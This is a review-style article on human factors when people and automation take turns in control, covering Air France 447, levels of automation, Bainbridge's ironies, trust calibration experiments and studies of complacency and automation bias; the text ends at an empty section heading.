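# Human factors problems when people and automation take turns in control

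## What traded control is and why it was expected to cause trouble

In traded control, a person and an automated system do the same task at different times. An airliner's autopilot flies the cruise, and the pilots take the controls for take-off and usually for landing. A car holds its own speed and lane on a motorway until it meets conditions outside its limits, and then the driver has to drive. Automation, in this literature, means a machine doing something a person used to do, and a takeover is when the person resumes doing it. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have worried about takeovers for more than forty years. They fear that people who mostly watch a machine will trust it too much or too little, lose track of what it is doing, respond late or badly when it stops, and forget how to do the job themselves.

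The loss of Air France flight 447 shows how much a crew may have to do when taking over from automation. In the early hours of 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, with autopilot and automatic thrust engaged, when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat said "I have the controls", as he was trained to do. According to the July 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, he then had to fly by hand and hold the flight path while his colleague monitored it. Within a limited time, they also had to recognise that the speed readings were unreliable, then recall and apply the procedure for that fault. They needed to know how the aircraft responds to the stick in thin air, why the autopilot had disconnected, and that the flight-control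 computers had switched to a mode with fewer protections against stalling, all of which had hardly mattered a moment earlier.

Three seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the central display showed no message pointing to airspeed. The aircraft had rolled more than 8 degrees to the right in two seconds with no input from either pilot. The pilot flying responded with roll inputs that went almost from stop to stop, and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but by the time it recovered the aircraft was near 37,000 feet, still climbing and some 50 knots slower. It stalled and hit the sea 4 minutes 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA considered the initial surprise normal for any crew. It also found that crews in earlier cases of lost airspeed in cruise had never applied the emergency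 manoeuvre either, which makes it hard to attribute the whole event to two unusually weak pilots.

### Trading, sharing and supervising

The terms "shared control" and "traded control" come from undersea robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) defined them in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. By their definition, a person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. For example, an operator trades control by starting a stored routine for unscrewing a nut, letting the computer run the arm, and taking the arm back once the nut is off. If the operator and computer both moved the arm throughout, they would be sharing control.

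Supervisory control, a term that Sheridan also did much to establish, describes the person's role rather than the handover of the task. A supervisor sets goals, monitors the automation and intervenes when needed, and many interventions leave the machine in charge. The crew of flight 447 were supervising when they selected a new heading about 12 degrees to the left to avoid weather, because the autopilot kept flying the aircraft. Control passed to them about two minutes later, at 2:10:05, when the autopilot disconnected. People who trade control with a machine nearly always supervise it in between, so writers often use "traded control" and "supervisory control" interchangeably, but a supervisor can go a whole shift without taking over.

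A trade can also involve only part of a task. Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019), in *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, describe trading as the delegation of tasks or subtasks and their later return, and they separate three layers of moving a vehicle. Control keeps the vehicle stable and pointed the right way, and it leaves the least time to think. Guidance covers the next manoeuvre, and navigation covers the route. The pilots of flight 447 had kept navigation and much of the guidance during the cruise, and the automation returned control to them without notice.

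Two kinds of system resemble shared or traded control but are neither. The first is a warning or decision aid, which offers information or advice while the person still decides and acts. The machine never has the task, so it cannot hand it back. The second is a system that recommends a decision to a human reviewer. Sheridan's diagrams show a physical circuit, with information coming in from sensors and instructions going out to actuators. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that a system that only recommends decisions has no such return path, so "human in the loop" is a poor metaphor for it. If they are right, findings about pilots and drivers who take over a moving vehicle do not automatically apply to officials who check a computer's recommendations.

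Stability augmentation can also be mistaken for traded control. Some military aircraft are aerodynamically unstable, and a computer makes rapid corrections that no pilot could make by hand. The pilot and computer act at the same time but on different tasks, and the pilot cannot take over if the computer fails, because the aircraft cannot fly without it.

The distinctions apply to each control input separately, so a single car can fall under several at once. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, trades control of speed, because either the system or the driver works the accelerator and brake. A lane-keeping system running at the same time shares control of steering if it applies gentle torque to the wheel while the driver also holds it. Some researchers favour sharing because it keeps the driver's hands and attention on the task, though others dispute this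 argument.

### Levels and stages of automation

The term "trading" describes when the machine has the task, but not how much the machine does during that time. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-point scale for this, and the form now in common use is as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
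| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

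A forced takeover moves the pilot down several levels of this scale at once. An autopilot in cruise is at around level 7, since it flies the aircraft and the displays show what it is doing. When it disconnects, the pilot is at or near level 1 a second later, skipping the levels in between, where the machine would still propose actions for the pilot to approve.

The scale's obvious weakness is that it treats a job as one decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages, each of which designers can automate to a different degree. An A330 cockpit has an example of each. Information acquisition is sensing, as when the weather radar scans for storms ahead. Information analysis turns readings into something a person can use, such as the highest advisable altitude for the conditions,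 which the aircraft's computers work out. The crew of flight 447 discussed this figure several times in the half hour before the accident. Action selection proposes what to do. The flight director does this with two bars on the main display that show the pitch and bank to follow, and the pilot can obey or ignore them. Action implementation carries out the action, as when the autopilot moves the control surfaces itself.

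The four stages can fail separately. On flight 447 the autopilot disconnected and stayed off, but the flight director bars disappeared and later came back without any action by the crew. According to the BEA, at one point the bars indicated a nose-up input after the other pilot had asked for a descent. A single number on a ten-point scale cannot describe this situation, in which the pilot flying was implementing actions while the flight director was still intermittently selecting them.

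Driving has its own scale, from the engineering body SAE International, with six levels numbered 0 to 5. Levels 2 and 3, which matter most here, are both traded control. At Level 2 the car both steers and controls its speed, but the driver has the tedious job of watching the road throughout and must be ready to step in without warning. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under stated conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The driver may attend to something else, such as a film or an email, but must return to driving when the car requests it. The time budget is the interval between that request and the moment when the driver must have regained control.

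Researchers disagree about how far such scales can be relied on. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the ten descriptions more seriously than expected. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex industrial processes, report that human factors models have had little success in predicting how well those operators perform. They suspect that models built on stages of information processing may not describe what operators of complex systems do. The scales are safest as a vocabulary for comparing designs, and whether a higher level of automation makes failures worse has to be tested empirically.

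### Bainbridge's argument

Doubts about how to divide work between people and machines go back at least to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what each does better to guide that division. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, found this approach too narrow. They thought the question was now whether designers should automate a function, rather than whether they could, and they suspected that cockpit automation had already passed its optimum.

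*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) stated the worry in the form most later writers know. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London, and her five-page paper dealt mainly with industrial process plants. She reported no experiment of her own. She supported her argument with other people's studies and with experience of control rooms, and its strength depends on its five steps.

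1. Designers automate what they can. The person receives whatever is left over, which Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". She offered this as an observation about engineers who see the operator as unreliable and want to remove him, and cited no survey of design projects. Records of how design teams actually divided the work would test it. The claim gains support if the operator's duties match the list of things that were technically hard to automate. It loses support if teams commonly start from what a person needs in order to stay competent, and hold back automation that they could have built.

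2. The person keeps the jobs of monitoring the machine and taking over from it. Operating rules can confirm this directly, and for airline pilots and Level 2 drivers they do. But it does not hold everywhere, and Bainbridge marked the exceptions herself. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. Where a failure develops within seconds, as in a pressurised-water reactor, only an automatic response is fast enough, and if no reliable one exists and the costs of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The argument therefore bites on systems that cannot simply stop, such as an aircraft in flight, and on failures slow enough for a person to matter. She also doubted that people can do the monitoring at all. Citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance research of 1950, she wrote that nobody can keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour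 on a display where very little happens. Mackworth's experiments measured a decline in the signals that people detected, which is a weaker result than impossibility. Detection rates from working control rooms would be better evidence either way.

3. A successful takeover needs practised skill and up-to-date knowledge of the process. For skill, Bainbridge pointed to studies in which process operators had to move a plant's output to a new level. Experienced operators did it smoothly with few actions, and with inexperienced ones the output swung back and forth around the target. For knowledge, she noted that operators of manual plants may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. The habit suggests that operators value such knowledge, and does not measure how much worse they would do without it. An experiment could, by giving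 the same fault to people who had been running the process and to people who had just sat down. If the newcomers coped equally well with a good display, this step would fail.

4. Automation takes away both the skill and the knowledge. Physical skills decay without use, above all the sense of how hard and when to act, so that a once experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Understanding of the process fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often. Bainbridge added a concern about generations: the first automated plants had former manual operators to watch them, and their successors would never have had those skills to begin with. The strongest test would follow the same people before and after a long period with automation, alongside a group that kept working by hand. Accident records are a poor substitute. In the six months before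 the accident, the pilot flying on flight 447 had logged 368 hours but only 16 landings and 18 take-offs, which fits the picture of long supervision and little handling. Yet the BEA pointed to a lack of practical training in flying by hand at high altitude, and a pilot cannot lose a skill that nobody taught him.

5. So the person is least prepared when most needed. This conclusion requires one more assumption, which Bainbridge stated: when a takeover is necessary, something has probably gone wrong, so the situation calls for unusual actions and for more skill than average. That is plausible for failures and false for planned handovers, such as a driver resuming control at a familiar motorway exit. The direct test gives one group automation that fails and has another group control the same process by hand throughout, then compares how they deal with an identical emergency. If the supervisors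 do as well, the conclusion is wrong, whatever the merits of the steps before it.

Even if every step of this argument is correct, automation does not necessarily make a system less safe. People may be less prepared for failures, but failures may also be rarer, and an autopilot that rarely hands back control can save more lives in routine flying than are lost in poor takeovers. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training that person. She did not argue for a return to manual control.

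Her other evidence was an anecdote about an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to the people who have it, since a worker who knows he can take over is in a different position from one who has the responsibility but not the ability to do so. A single plant cannot show how common such behaviour is, but it does show that people can refuse the role of supervisor as well as become too passive in it.

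Regulators have since written this concern into design rules. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires designers to give users an active role through meaningful tasks at every level of automation, because less involved users may respond more slowly to emergencies and, in the long term, lose knowledge and skill. The rule is cautiously worded, and it is better evidence of what experts believed than of whether they were right. Later reviews have tried to establish how far the problems have persisted. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Where managers found that idea laughable, they would have to pay for simulators. She also noted that nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has foreseen. For those faults she recommended training in general problem-solving strategies, since she thought it ironic to train operators to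 follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

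## Trust, reliance and what it means for trust to be calibrated

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. The night-shift operators in Bainbridge's anecdote switched their plant to manual when no manager was there to stop them. We can't tell from this whether they distrusted the automatic controls or thought the controls worked well but preferred to run the plant themselves.

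Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance means leaving a task to the machine or acting on its output. Lee and See link trust to reliance with a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs about the machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See rejected those definitions for work on automation because these would mix the effect of trust with the effects of workload, self-confidence and anything else that influences whether a person uses the machine.

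How much people rely on automation depends on more than how much they trust it. A pilot who suspects that the autopilot is drifting may still rely on it because he is busy with an engine fire. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Another may trust the machine but work by hand because she enjoys the work or wants to stay in practice. The remedy depends on the reason. Telling the busy pilot more about the autopilot's faults would not help him, but another person to share the work might.

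### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Lee and See draw it as a graph with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust is calibrated along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, where trust exceeds capability, and points below it represent distrust, where trust falls short of capability.

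Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley had sorted the resulting behaviour in 1997 into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and it belongs above the diagonal because overtrust tends to produce it. Disuse is failing to rely on automation when one should, and it belongs below the diagonal. Lee and See give the example of paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without regard to the effect on the people who must work with it. It does not belong on the graph because the operator's trust plays no part in that decision. Abuse can still lead to misuse or disuse, for instance when a company orders staff to use a system that they have good reason to doubt.

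A person whose trust roughly matches a system's capability on average can still trust it too much or too little in particular situations. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a lane-keeping system handles nearly every bend in dry weather but only four in five in heavy rain. A driver whose trust drops from 8 out of 10 to 7 when the rain starts has poor resolution, because her trust has changed much less than the system's capability. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. With high functional specificity, she trusts the speed control and the lane keeping separately, each on its own record. With high temporal specificity, her trust follows what the system can do at that moment, falling in fog and recovering when the fog lifts. The crew of flight 447 needed both kinds of specificity once the autopilot and the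 flight director began to behave differently.

People base their trust in automation on more than its record. Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust, which are performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether its method suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). Someone new to a system has not seen it perform but may have read what it is for, so their trust can start high on the basis of purpose alone. Trust with only one of these bases is more fragile than trust with several.

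Trust and capability are not measured on the same scale, although the graph's diagonal assumes they are. So nobody can say whether a trust rating of 7 out of 10 is right for a controller that works 93 per cent of the time. Researchers can test resolution and specificity more easily than calibration, by changing the machine and watching whether trust changes with it.

### The pasteurisation plant

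John Lee and Neville Moray ran a series of experiments, published in 1992 and 1994, in which participants operated a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant with the time lags and feedback loops of a real one. The plant had three main controls: the juice feed pump, the steam pump and the heater. Participants could run each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and could switch at any time. Their goal was to produce as much juice as possible. Overheated juice burned, and underheated juice had to go through again.

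Lee and Moray then introduced faults. A control set to one value would deliver another, with an average error of 15, 20, 30 or 35 per cent and some random variation around it. At the worst setting, an operator who asked for 14 units might get about 9 or about 19. Some faults were transient and others persisted. The operators rated their trust in the system from 1 to 10, and Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the way the ratings moved from trial to trial. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce it with its coefficients:

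trust(t) = 0.570 × trust(t−1) − 0.740 × fault(t) + 0.740 × 0.400 × fault(t−1) + 0.062 × performance(t) − 0.062 × 0.210 × performance(t−1)

Here *t* is the current trial and *t*−1 is the one before. Fault is a code from 1 to 4 for the four sizes of error, or 0 when there is no error. Performance is the plant's output as a percentage of the best possible output.

- The first term is inertia. Operators carried 57 per cent of their previous rating into the next trial, whatever happened in it.
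- The second is the immediate damage. Each step up in the size of a fault took 0.74 points off trust in the same trial, so the largest fault took off almost 3 points.
- The third has a plus sign, which looks odd at first. The inertia term would by itself carry over 57 per cent of the previous trial's loss, and this term cancels about 70 per cent of what is carried over.
- The fourth and fifth do the same for output. A fall of 10 percentage points in performance cost about 0.6 points of trust at once, and the last term again softens the after-effect.

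In Lee and Moray's model, if the largest fault lasts for one trial and output holds steady, trust falls by 2.96 points. It is still 0.50 points down in the next trial, then 0.29, then 0.16. If the fault persists, trust is down 2.96 points in the first trial, 3.46 by the second and 3.75 by the third, and it levels off about 4.1 points below where it began. In the experiments, faults also cut production, which made the losses of trust larger. Lee and Moray found that adding earlier trials to the model did not improve the fit, so what happened two or three trials ago seemed to matter only through its effect on the previous trust rating.

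The equation describes changes in trust better than its level. As Raeth and Reising print it, it has no constant term, and trust in a faultless plant at full output would end up at about 11.4 on a scale that stops at 10. The equation also describes novices working at a slow pace, whereas Raeth and Reising wanted to use it in combat aircraft, so that a computer could estimate how much work a pilot would be willing to hand over. For this they added a term for danger and a longer memory for experienced pilots, but admitted they had no data for extending the fault scale to complete failure. Their simulated pilots behave plausibly, but nobody had yet compared them with real ones.

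In the next experiment, reported in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) found that trust alone was a poor guide to whether operators chose automatic or manual control. Their choice depended on the difference between their trust in the automatic controller and their confidence in running the plant by hand. For example, an operator whose trust is 6 will tend to take over if their self-confidence is 8, and to leave the controller on if it is 4. A model built on the two ratings accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in how much people used the three controllers. Not all of this can be credited to trust, because the model also included each operator's previous use of the automation and individual bias towards automatic or manual control, and habit alone can predict a good deal. The model held up when Lee repeated the experiment with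 other fault conditions.

Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants had more confidence in themselves than in the automation, even though its performance was derived from their own and was equally good. In another, a navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust in it and use of it more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one.

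In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) used data from 24 people who each ran a later version of the plant for 38 four-minute trials, with faults sometimes in the automatic control and sometimes in the manual. Participants' choices were abrupt, and they mostly used a single mode throughout a trial. Gao and Lee therefore modelled a preference, equal to trust minus self-confidence, that drifts with experience and triggers a switch only when it crosses a threshold. The model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in the four experimental conditions, but they chose some of its settings to fit the same data, so those figures don't show how well it would predict new results. Comparisons between settings are more informative. In the condition with the best fit, removing the threshold cut the variance explained from 79 per cent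 to 6, while letting trust follow the operator's latest beliefs without a lag cut it only to 77. In these data, reluctance to switch did far more than slow-moving trust to keep people in the same mode.

The threshold helps to explain why trust may not recover after a fault. An operator who has taken over a pump cannot see how well the automatic controller would now run it. If someone repairs the controller, she gets no evidence of the repair until she tries the controller again, which she has little reason to do. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust in the pasteurisation plant did not fully recover when reliability improved. They also report that when automation starts badly and improves, operators trust it less than its later record deserves, and that trust survives better when reliability starts high and then declines. Small faults with unpredictable results reduced trust more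 than a large constant error, for which operators could learn to compensate. Several studies found a level of reliability below which trust falls steeply, but they put it at 90, 70 and 60 per cent, so it probably depends on the task.

Better feedback can shorten the delay between a fault and people's response to it. In the experiment that Gao and Lee modelled, some participants heard a continuous sound that varied with the state of the plant, while others heard noise unrelated to it. Those who heard the meaningful sound had better-calibrated trust, and they adjusted both their trust and their use of the automation faster in response to faults.

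### When relying is the right choice

These experiments show what operators do, but calling any of it misuse or disuse requires a standard for what they should have done. By the usual standard, a person should rely on the automation when the expected loss from doing so is lower than the expected loss from checking it or doing the job by hand.

Suppose that the automation fails on a fraction *p* of occasions and that each failure nobody catches costs *L*. Relying on it unchecked then costs *pL* on average. A check costs *c* and catches a fraction *d* of the failures, so checking every time costs *c* plus *p*(1 − *d*)*L* for the failures that slip through. Relying unchecked is cheaper when *pL* is less than *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, and this reduces to

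*p* < *c* / (*dL*)

Suppose the pasteuriser's controller spoils one batch in 1,000, and a spoiled batch that gets through costs £10,000. A check costs £2 of the operator's time and catches 90 per cent of failures. The threshold for checking is 2 / 9,000, or one failure in 4,500 batches. The controller fails more often than that, so the operator should check it. The table gives the average cost per batch when one or two of these figures are changed.

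| Failure rate | Cost of a missed failure | Cost of a check | Relying unchecked | Checking every time | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £10,000 | £2 | £10 | £3 | Check |
| 1 in 1,000 | £1,000 | £2 | £1 | £2.10 | Rely |
| 1 in 1,000 | £10,000 | £20 | £10 | £21 | Rely |
| 1 in 10,000 | £10,000 | £2 | £1 | £2.10 | Rely |
| 1 in 10,000 | £1,000,000 | £2 | £100 | £12 | Check |

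The automation is identical in the first three rows, but how far the operator should rely on it differs. In the last row, the automation is ten times as reliable as in the first, yet the operator should still check it. The right level of reliance therefore depends on more than the machine's reliability.

Working by hand has its own error rate. If the operator spoils one £10,000 batch in 200, manual control costs an average of £50 a batch, excluding labour. In the first row's situation, he should therefore check the controller and leave it running. If he notices its faults, loses trust and takes over, he is right that the controller is imperfect, but his decision makes the cost five times higher.

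Gao and Lee illustrate the choice between automatic and manual control with invented payoffs. In their example, either the automation has a fault or something compromises manual control. If the automation has a fault, automatic control loses 500 and manual control gains 200. If manual control is compromised, automatic control gains 500 and manual control loses 200. The two options break even when the chance of an automation fault is 50 per cent. If the loss from an undetected automation fault rises to 2,000 and the other payoffs stay the same, the break-even point drops to 24 per cent. Choosing by trust minus self-confidence comes close to choosing the option with the higher expected payoff when mistakes are equally harmful in either mode. When one mistake is much worse than the other, even an operator who judges both the machine and himself accurately would go wrong by choosing this way.

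Calibrated trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance. In *The more you know*, Kraus et al. (2019) describe calibrated trust in automated driving as trust that exactly matches the system's capabilities, as shown by the absence of both misuse and disuse. The first part is the standard definition, but the second doesn't follow from it. A driver may know precisely how good the system is and still misuse it because she misjudges how serious a crash would be or overestimates the effort of glancing at the road.

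By the same reasoning, a missed failure does not by itself prove that the operator relied on the automation unwisely. In every row marked "Rely" in the table, a sensible operator will let some failures through. Lee and See mention Moray's suggestion that people who miss failures may be monitoring about as often as they should, given how rare the failures are and what monitoring costs. Whether that excuses the operators in the complacency experiments depends on costs that the experimenters often did not specify.

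The rule is harder to apply outside a worked example, because *p* is rarely known when it is small. A controller that fails once in 1,000 batches will complete its first 1,000 without a fault more than a third of the time. An operator who has seen only those batches cannot tell whether he is in the first row or the fourth, which call for opposite behaviour. He needs other information, such as the manufacturer's failure data or an understanding of how the controller works.

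### Measuring trust, and whether it explains anything

Most studies measure trust by asking people to rate it. Lee and Moray used a single rating from 1 to 10, and in some of their work they used separate ratings for the performance, process and purpose of the plant. Other questionnaires are designed for particular jobs. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (2003), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, presents an index for air traffic controllers' trust in their computer tools. Behavioural measures include the share of time a person leaves the automation on and how often they look at it. In the last of his four experiments, Lee found that operators monitored automatic controllers more often when they distrusted them, so how often people look at the automation is a useful second indicator.

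Ratings of trust do not always match behaviour. Lee and See cite research in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but neglected the automated aids more. Questionnaires about a person's general tendency to trust automation match behaviour less well than ratings of a particular machine. In one experiment that Lee and See report, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, against 18.7 per cent for those who scored low, the opposite of what the scale's name suggests. Behavioural measures do not depend on what people are willing to say, but a researcher who infers trust from the time spent in automatic mode assumes the link between trust and reliance that needs testing.

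Sceptics can object that using trust to explain reliance is circular. An investigator may say that a crew left the autopilot on because they trusted it too much, when the only evidence of that trust is that they left it on. Used this way, "trust" is a folk label, an everyday word that renames the behaviour without explaining it. Critics make a parallel objection to situation awareness. The objection about trust is fair for many accident reports, where nobody measured the crew's trust before the event and nobody can ask them afterwards.

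It fits the pasteurisation experiments less well. The operators rated their trust on a scale while a computer recorded which controls they left on automatic, so the two measures could have diverged. They were correlated once self-confidence was taken into account. The ratings were also more specific than a general mood would be. Lee and See report that a fault in one controller lowered trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones, and that trust in a controller varied independently of self-confidence in running the same part of the plant by hand. In a 2000 study, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues let people hand over control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, although the same program ran the pump in both cases. Trust predicted the decision to delegate more strongly when people thought they were dealing with a machine.

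A more careful sceptic could accept that trust and use are correlated but still call trust redundant, because faults both lower trust and make people switch to manual, so the history of faults might explain both. Gao and Lee's model lends this some support, since it calculates trust from the capabilities of the automation and the operator, and reproduces most of the variation in use without anyone's reported trust. But it does not explain why people with the same history behave differently. Lee's third experiment may help explain this, because the individual biases in his equations corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation. The decisive test would be whether a person's trust rating before a trial improves the prediction of what she does in it, when the model already includes the faults she has seen and what she did last time.

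The components of trust are less settled than its link with use. In 1996 Bonnie Muir and Moray reported that operators' trust in a simulated pasteuriser was based first on faith, then on the machine's dependability and finally on its predictability. In *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability, not faith, best predicted overall trust. Their participants also used automatic control more than the original ones had. A single overall rating may therefore reflect different judgements in different groups of people, which is a reason for caution in applying coefficients from one simulated pasteuriser to a cockpit or a car.

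## Overreliance: complacency and automation bias

Someone who relies too much on a machine may check it too rarely, which researchers call complacency. He may also accept its output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence himself, which they call automation bias. In the pasteurisation plant, an operator who leaves the heater on automatic and ignores the temperature for an hour is probably complacent. If he shuts the heater down because of a failure message, even though the thermometer beside the message reads normally, he shows automation bias.

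Overreliance can lead to errors of omission and commission. An omission error is a failure to respond to a problem because the machine did not signal it. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation from the machine. Complacency mostly produces omissions. Automation bias can produce both, because a person may treat the absence of an alarm as proof that all is well. Investigators therefore cannot tell from an omission alone whether the operator had stopped looking or had looked and trusted the lack of an alarm.

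*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two kinds of failure. Participants ran a simulated process with a diagnostic aid that was always right until, without warning, it stopped giving advice to one group and gave wrong advice to another. Missing advice made people slower and somewhat less accurate, while wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

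Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) traces both complacency and automation bias to attention. A person with several jobs gives less attention to the one that a machine is doing well. Because the machine rarely fails, skipping a check usually does no harm, and the person learns to check less. When the machine then fails to raise an alert, the person misses the problem, and when it gives wrong advice, the person follows it. A person can also look at a gauge that contradicts the machine without taking in the reading. Parasuraman and Manzey found these effects in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone does not remove them. They accepted that biased judgement may also play a part, since a person can notice the gauge and still decide to believe the computer.

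If competition for attention causes complacency, people whose only task is monitoring should do it well. The experiment that established complacency as a subject of laboratory research included a test of this prediction.

### The 1993 experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives the fullest account of the multi-task experiment. In that experiment, 24 adults manually kept a moving target centred and transferred fuel between tanks while a program monitored four gauges for them. A pointer drifted off centre 16 times every ten minutes. The program usually caught the malfunction, lit a red warning and reset the gauge within four seconds. When it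 missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault cleared itself.

Each person completed four half-hour sessions. Until the last 20 minutes of the final session, the program's reliability stayed constant for half the participants, catching 14 of the 16 malfunctions for some of them and 9 of the 16 for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. In those last 20 minutes, the program caught no malfunctions for any participant.

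The groups did not clearly differ in the first ten minutes, but a large gap had opened after about 20 minutes. Overall, people whose program varied in reliability detected about 82 per cent of its failures, while those whose program had constant reliability detected about 33 per cent. Both groups had detected most malfunctions in training, when they monitored the gauges themselves. When the program stopped working altogether, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

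In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch. They detected the failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. This fits the idea that the manual tasks drew attention away from the gauges. It is also evidence against the ideas that the failures were hard to see or that half an hour with an automated display is enough to dull vigilance.

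Among people whose program had constant reliability, those whose program missed 7 malfunctions in 16 monitored no better than those whose program missed 2. If they had been learning how reliable the program was and checking it accordingly, the first group should have checked far more. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people form a fixed view of a device early on when its behaviour never varies, an idea they took from the psychologist Ellen Langer. Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky later showed, in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, that a simple learning network reproduces both the basic complacency effect and the benefit of variable reliability. Because a network has no attitudes, these results alone do not establish that the participants had become self-satisfied.

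The participants were not flying an aircraft, and no airliner would use a system that failed between two and seven times every ten minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues expected complacency to limit performance after a total failure even when the automation was 99 to 100 per cent reliable, but they did not test this.

### Following an aid against the instruments

The 1993 program never gave a wrong instruction. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people whose aid sometimes gave wrong instructions with people who had no aid. The detailed figures come from *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this research.

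Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights lasting a little over eight minutes each. They tracked a target with a joystick and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered a red zone. There were 100 of these events in all. For half the students, an automated monitoring aid announced the events and recommended a response, but it missed six events and gave a wrong directive on another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the other instruments were always right.

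| How the aid handled the event | Number of events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced it correctly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Said nothing | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 (inferred from the total) |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

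Even so, the aid improved performance overall. Its users gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the faulty ones. If a mistake on a faulty event had been more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on an ordinary one, the aided group would have done worse overall. Either outcome is possible in a cockpit, because the events that a warning system fails to announce may be harmless or fatal.

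The students underestimated the aid's reliability. They put it at 81 per cent for announcing events and 82 per cent for its directives, when the true figure for both was 94 per cent. If those estimates are a fair measure of trust, the students trusted the aid less than its reliability warranted, yet still followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. Feelings of responsibility were a better guide to who did so. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong directives (0.66). They answered these questions after the flights, though, so some may have been explaining what they had just done.

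Skitka then looked for remedies with another 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in 48 pairs. Adding a second person, printing the word "Verify" beside every directive, and telling students in training that they must verify all failed to reduce either kind of error. Students whose training explained the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. A warning about bias may give people a reason to question the aid's messages, but they have no message to question when the aid fails to report an event.

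### How often should a monitor look?

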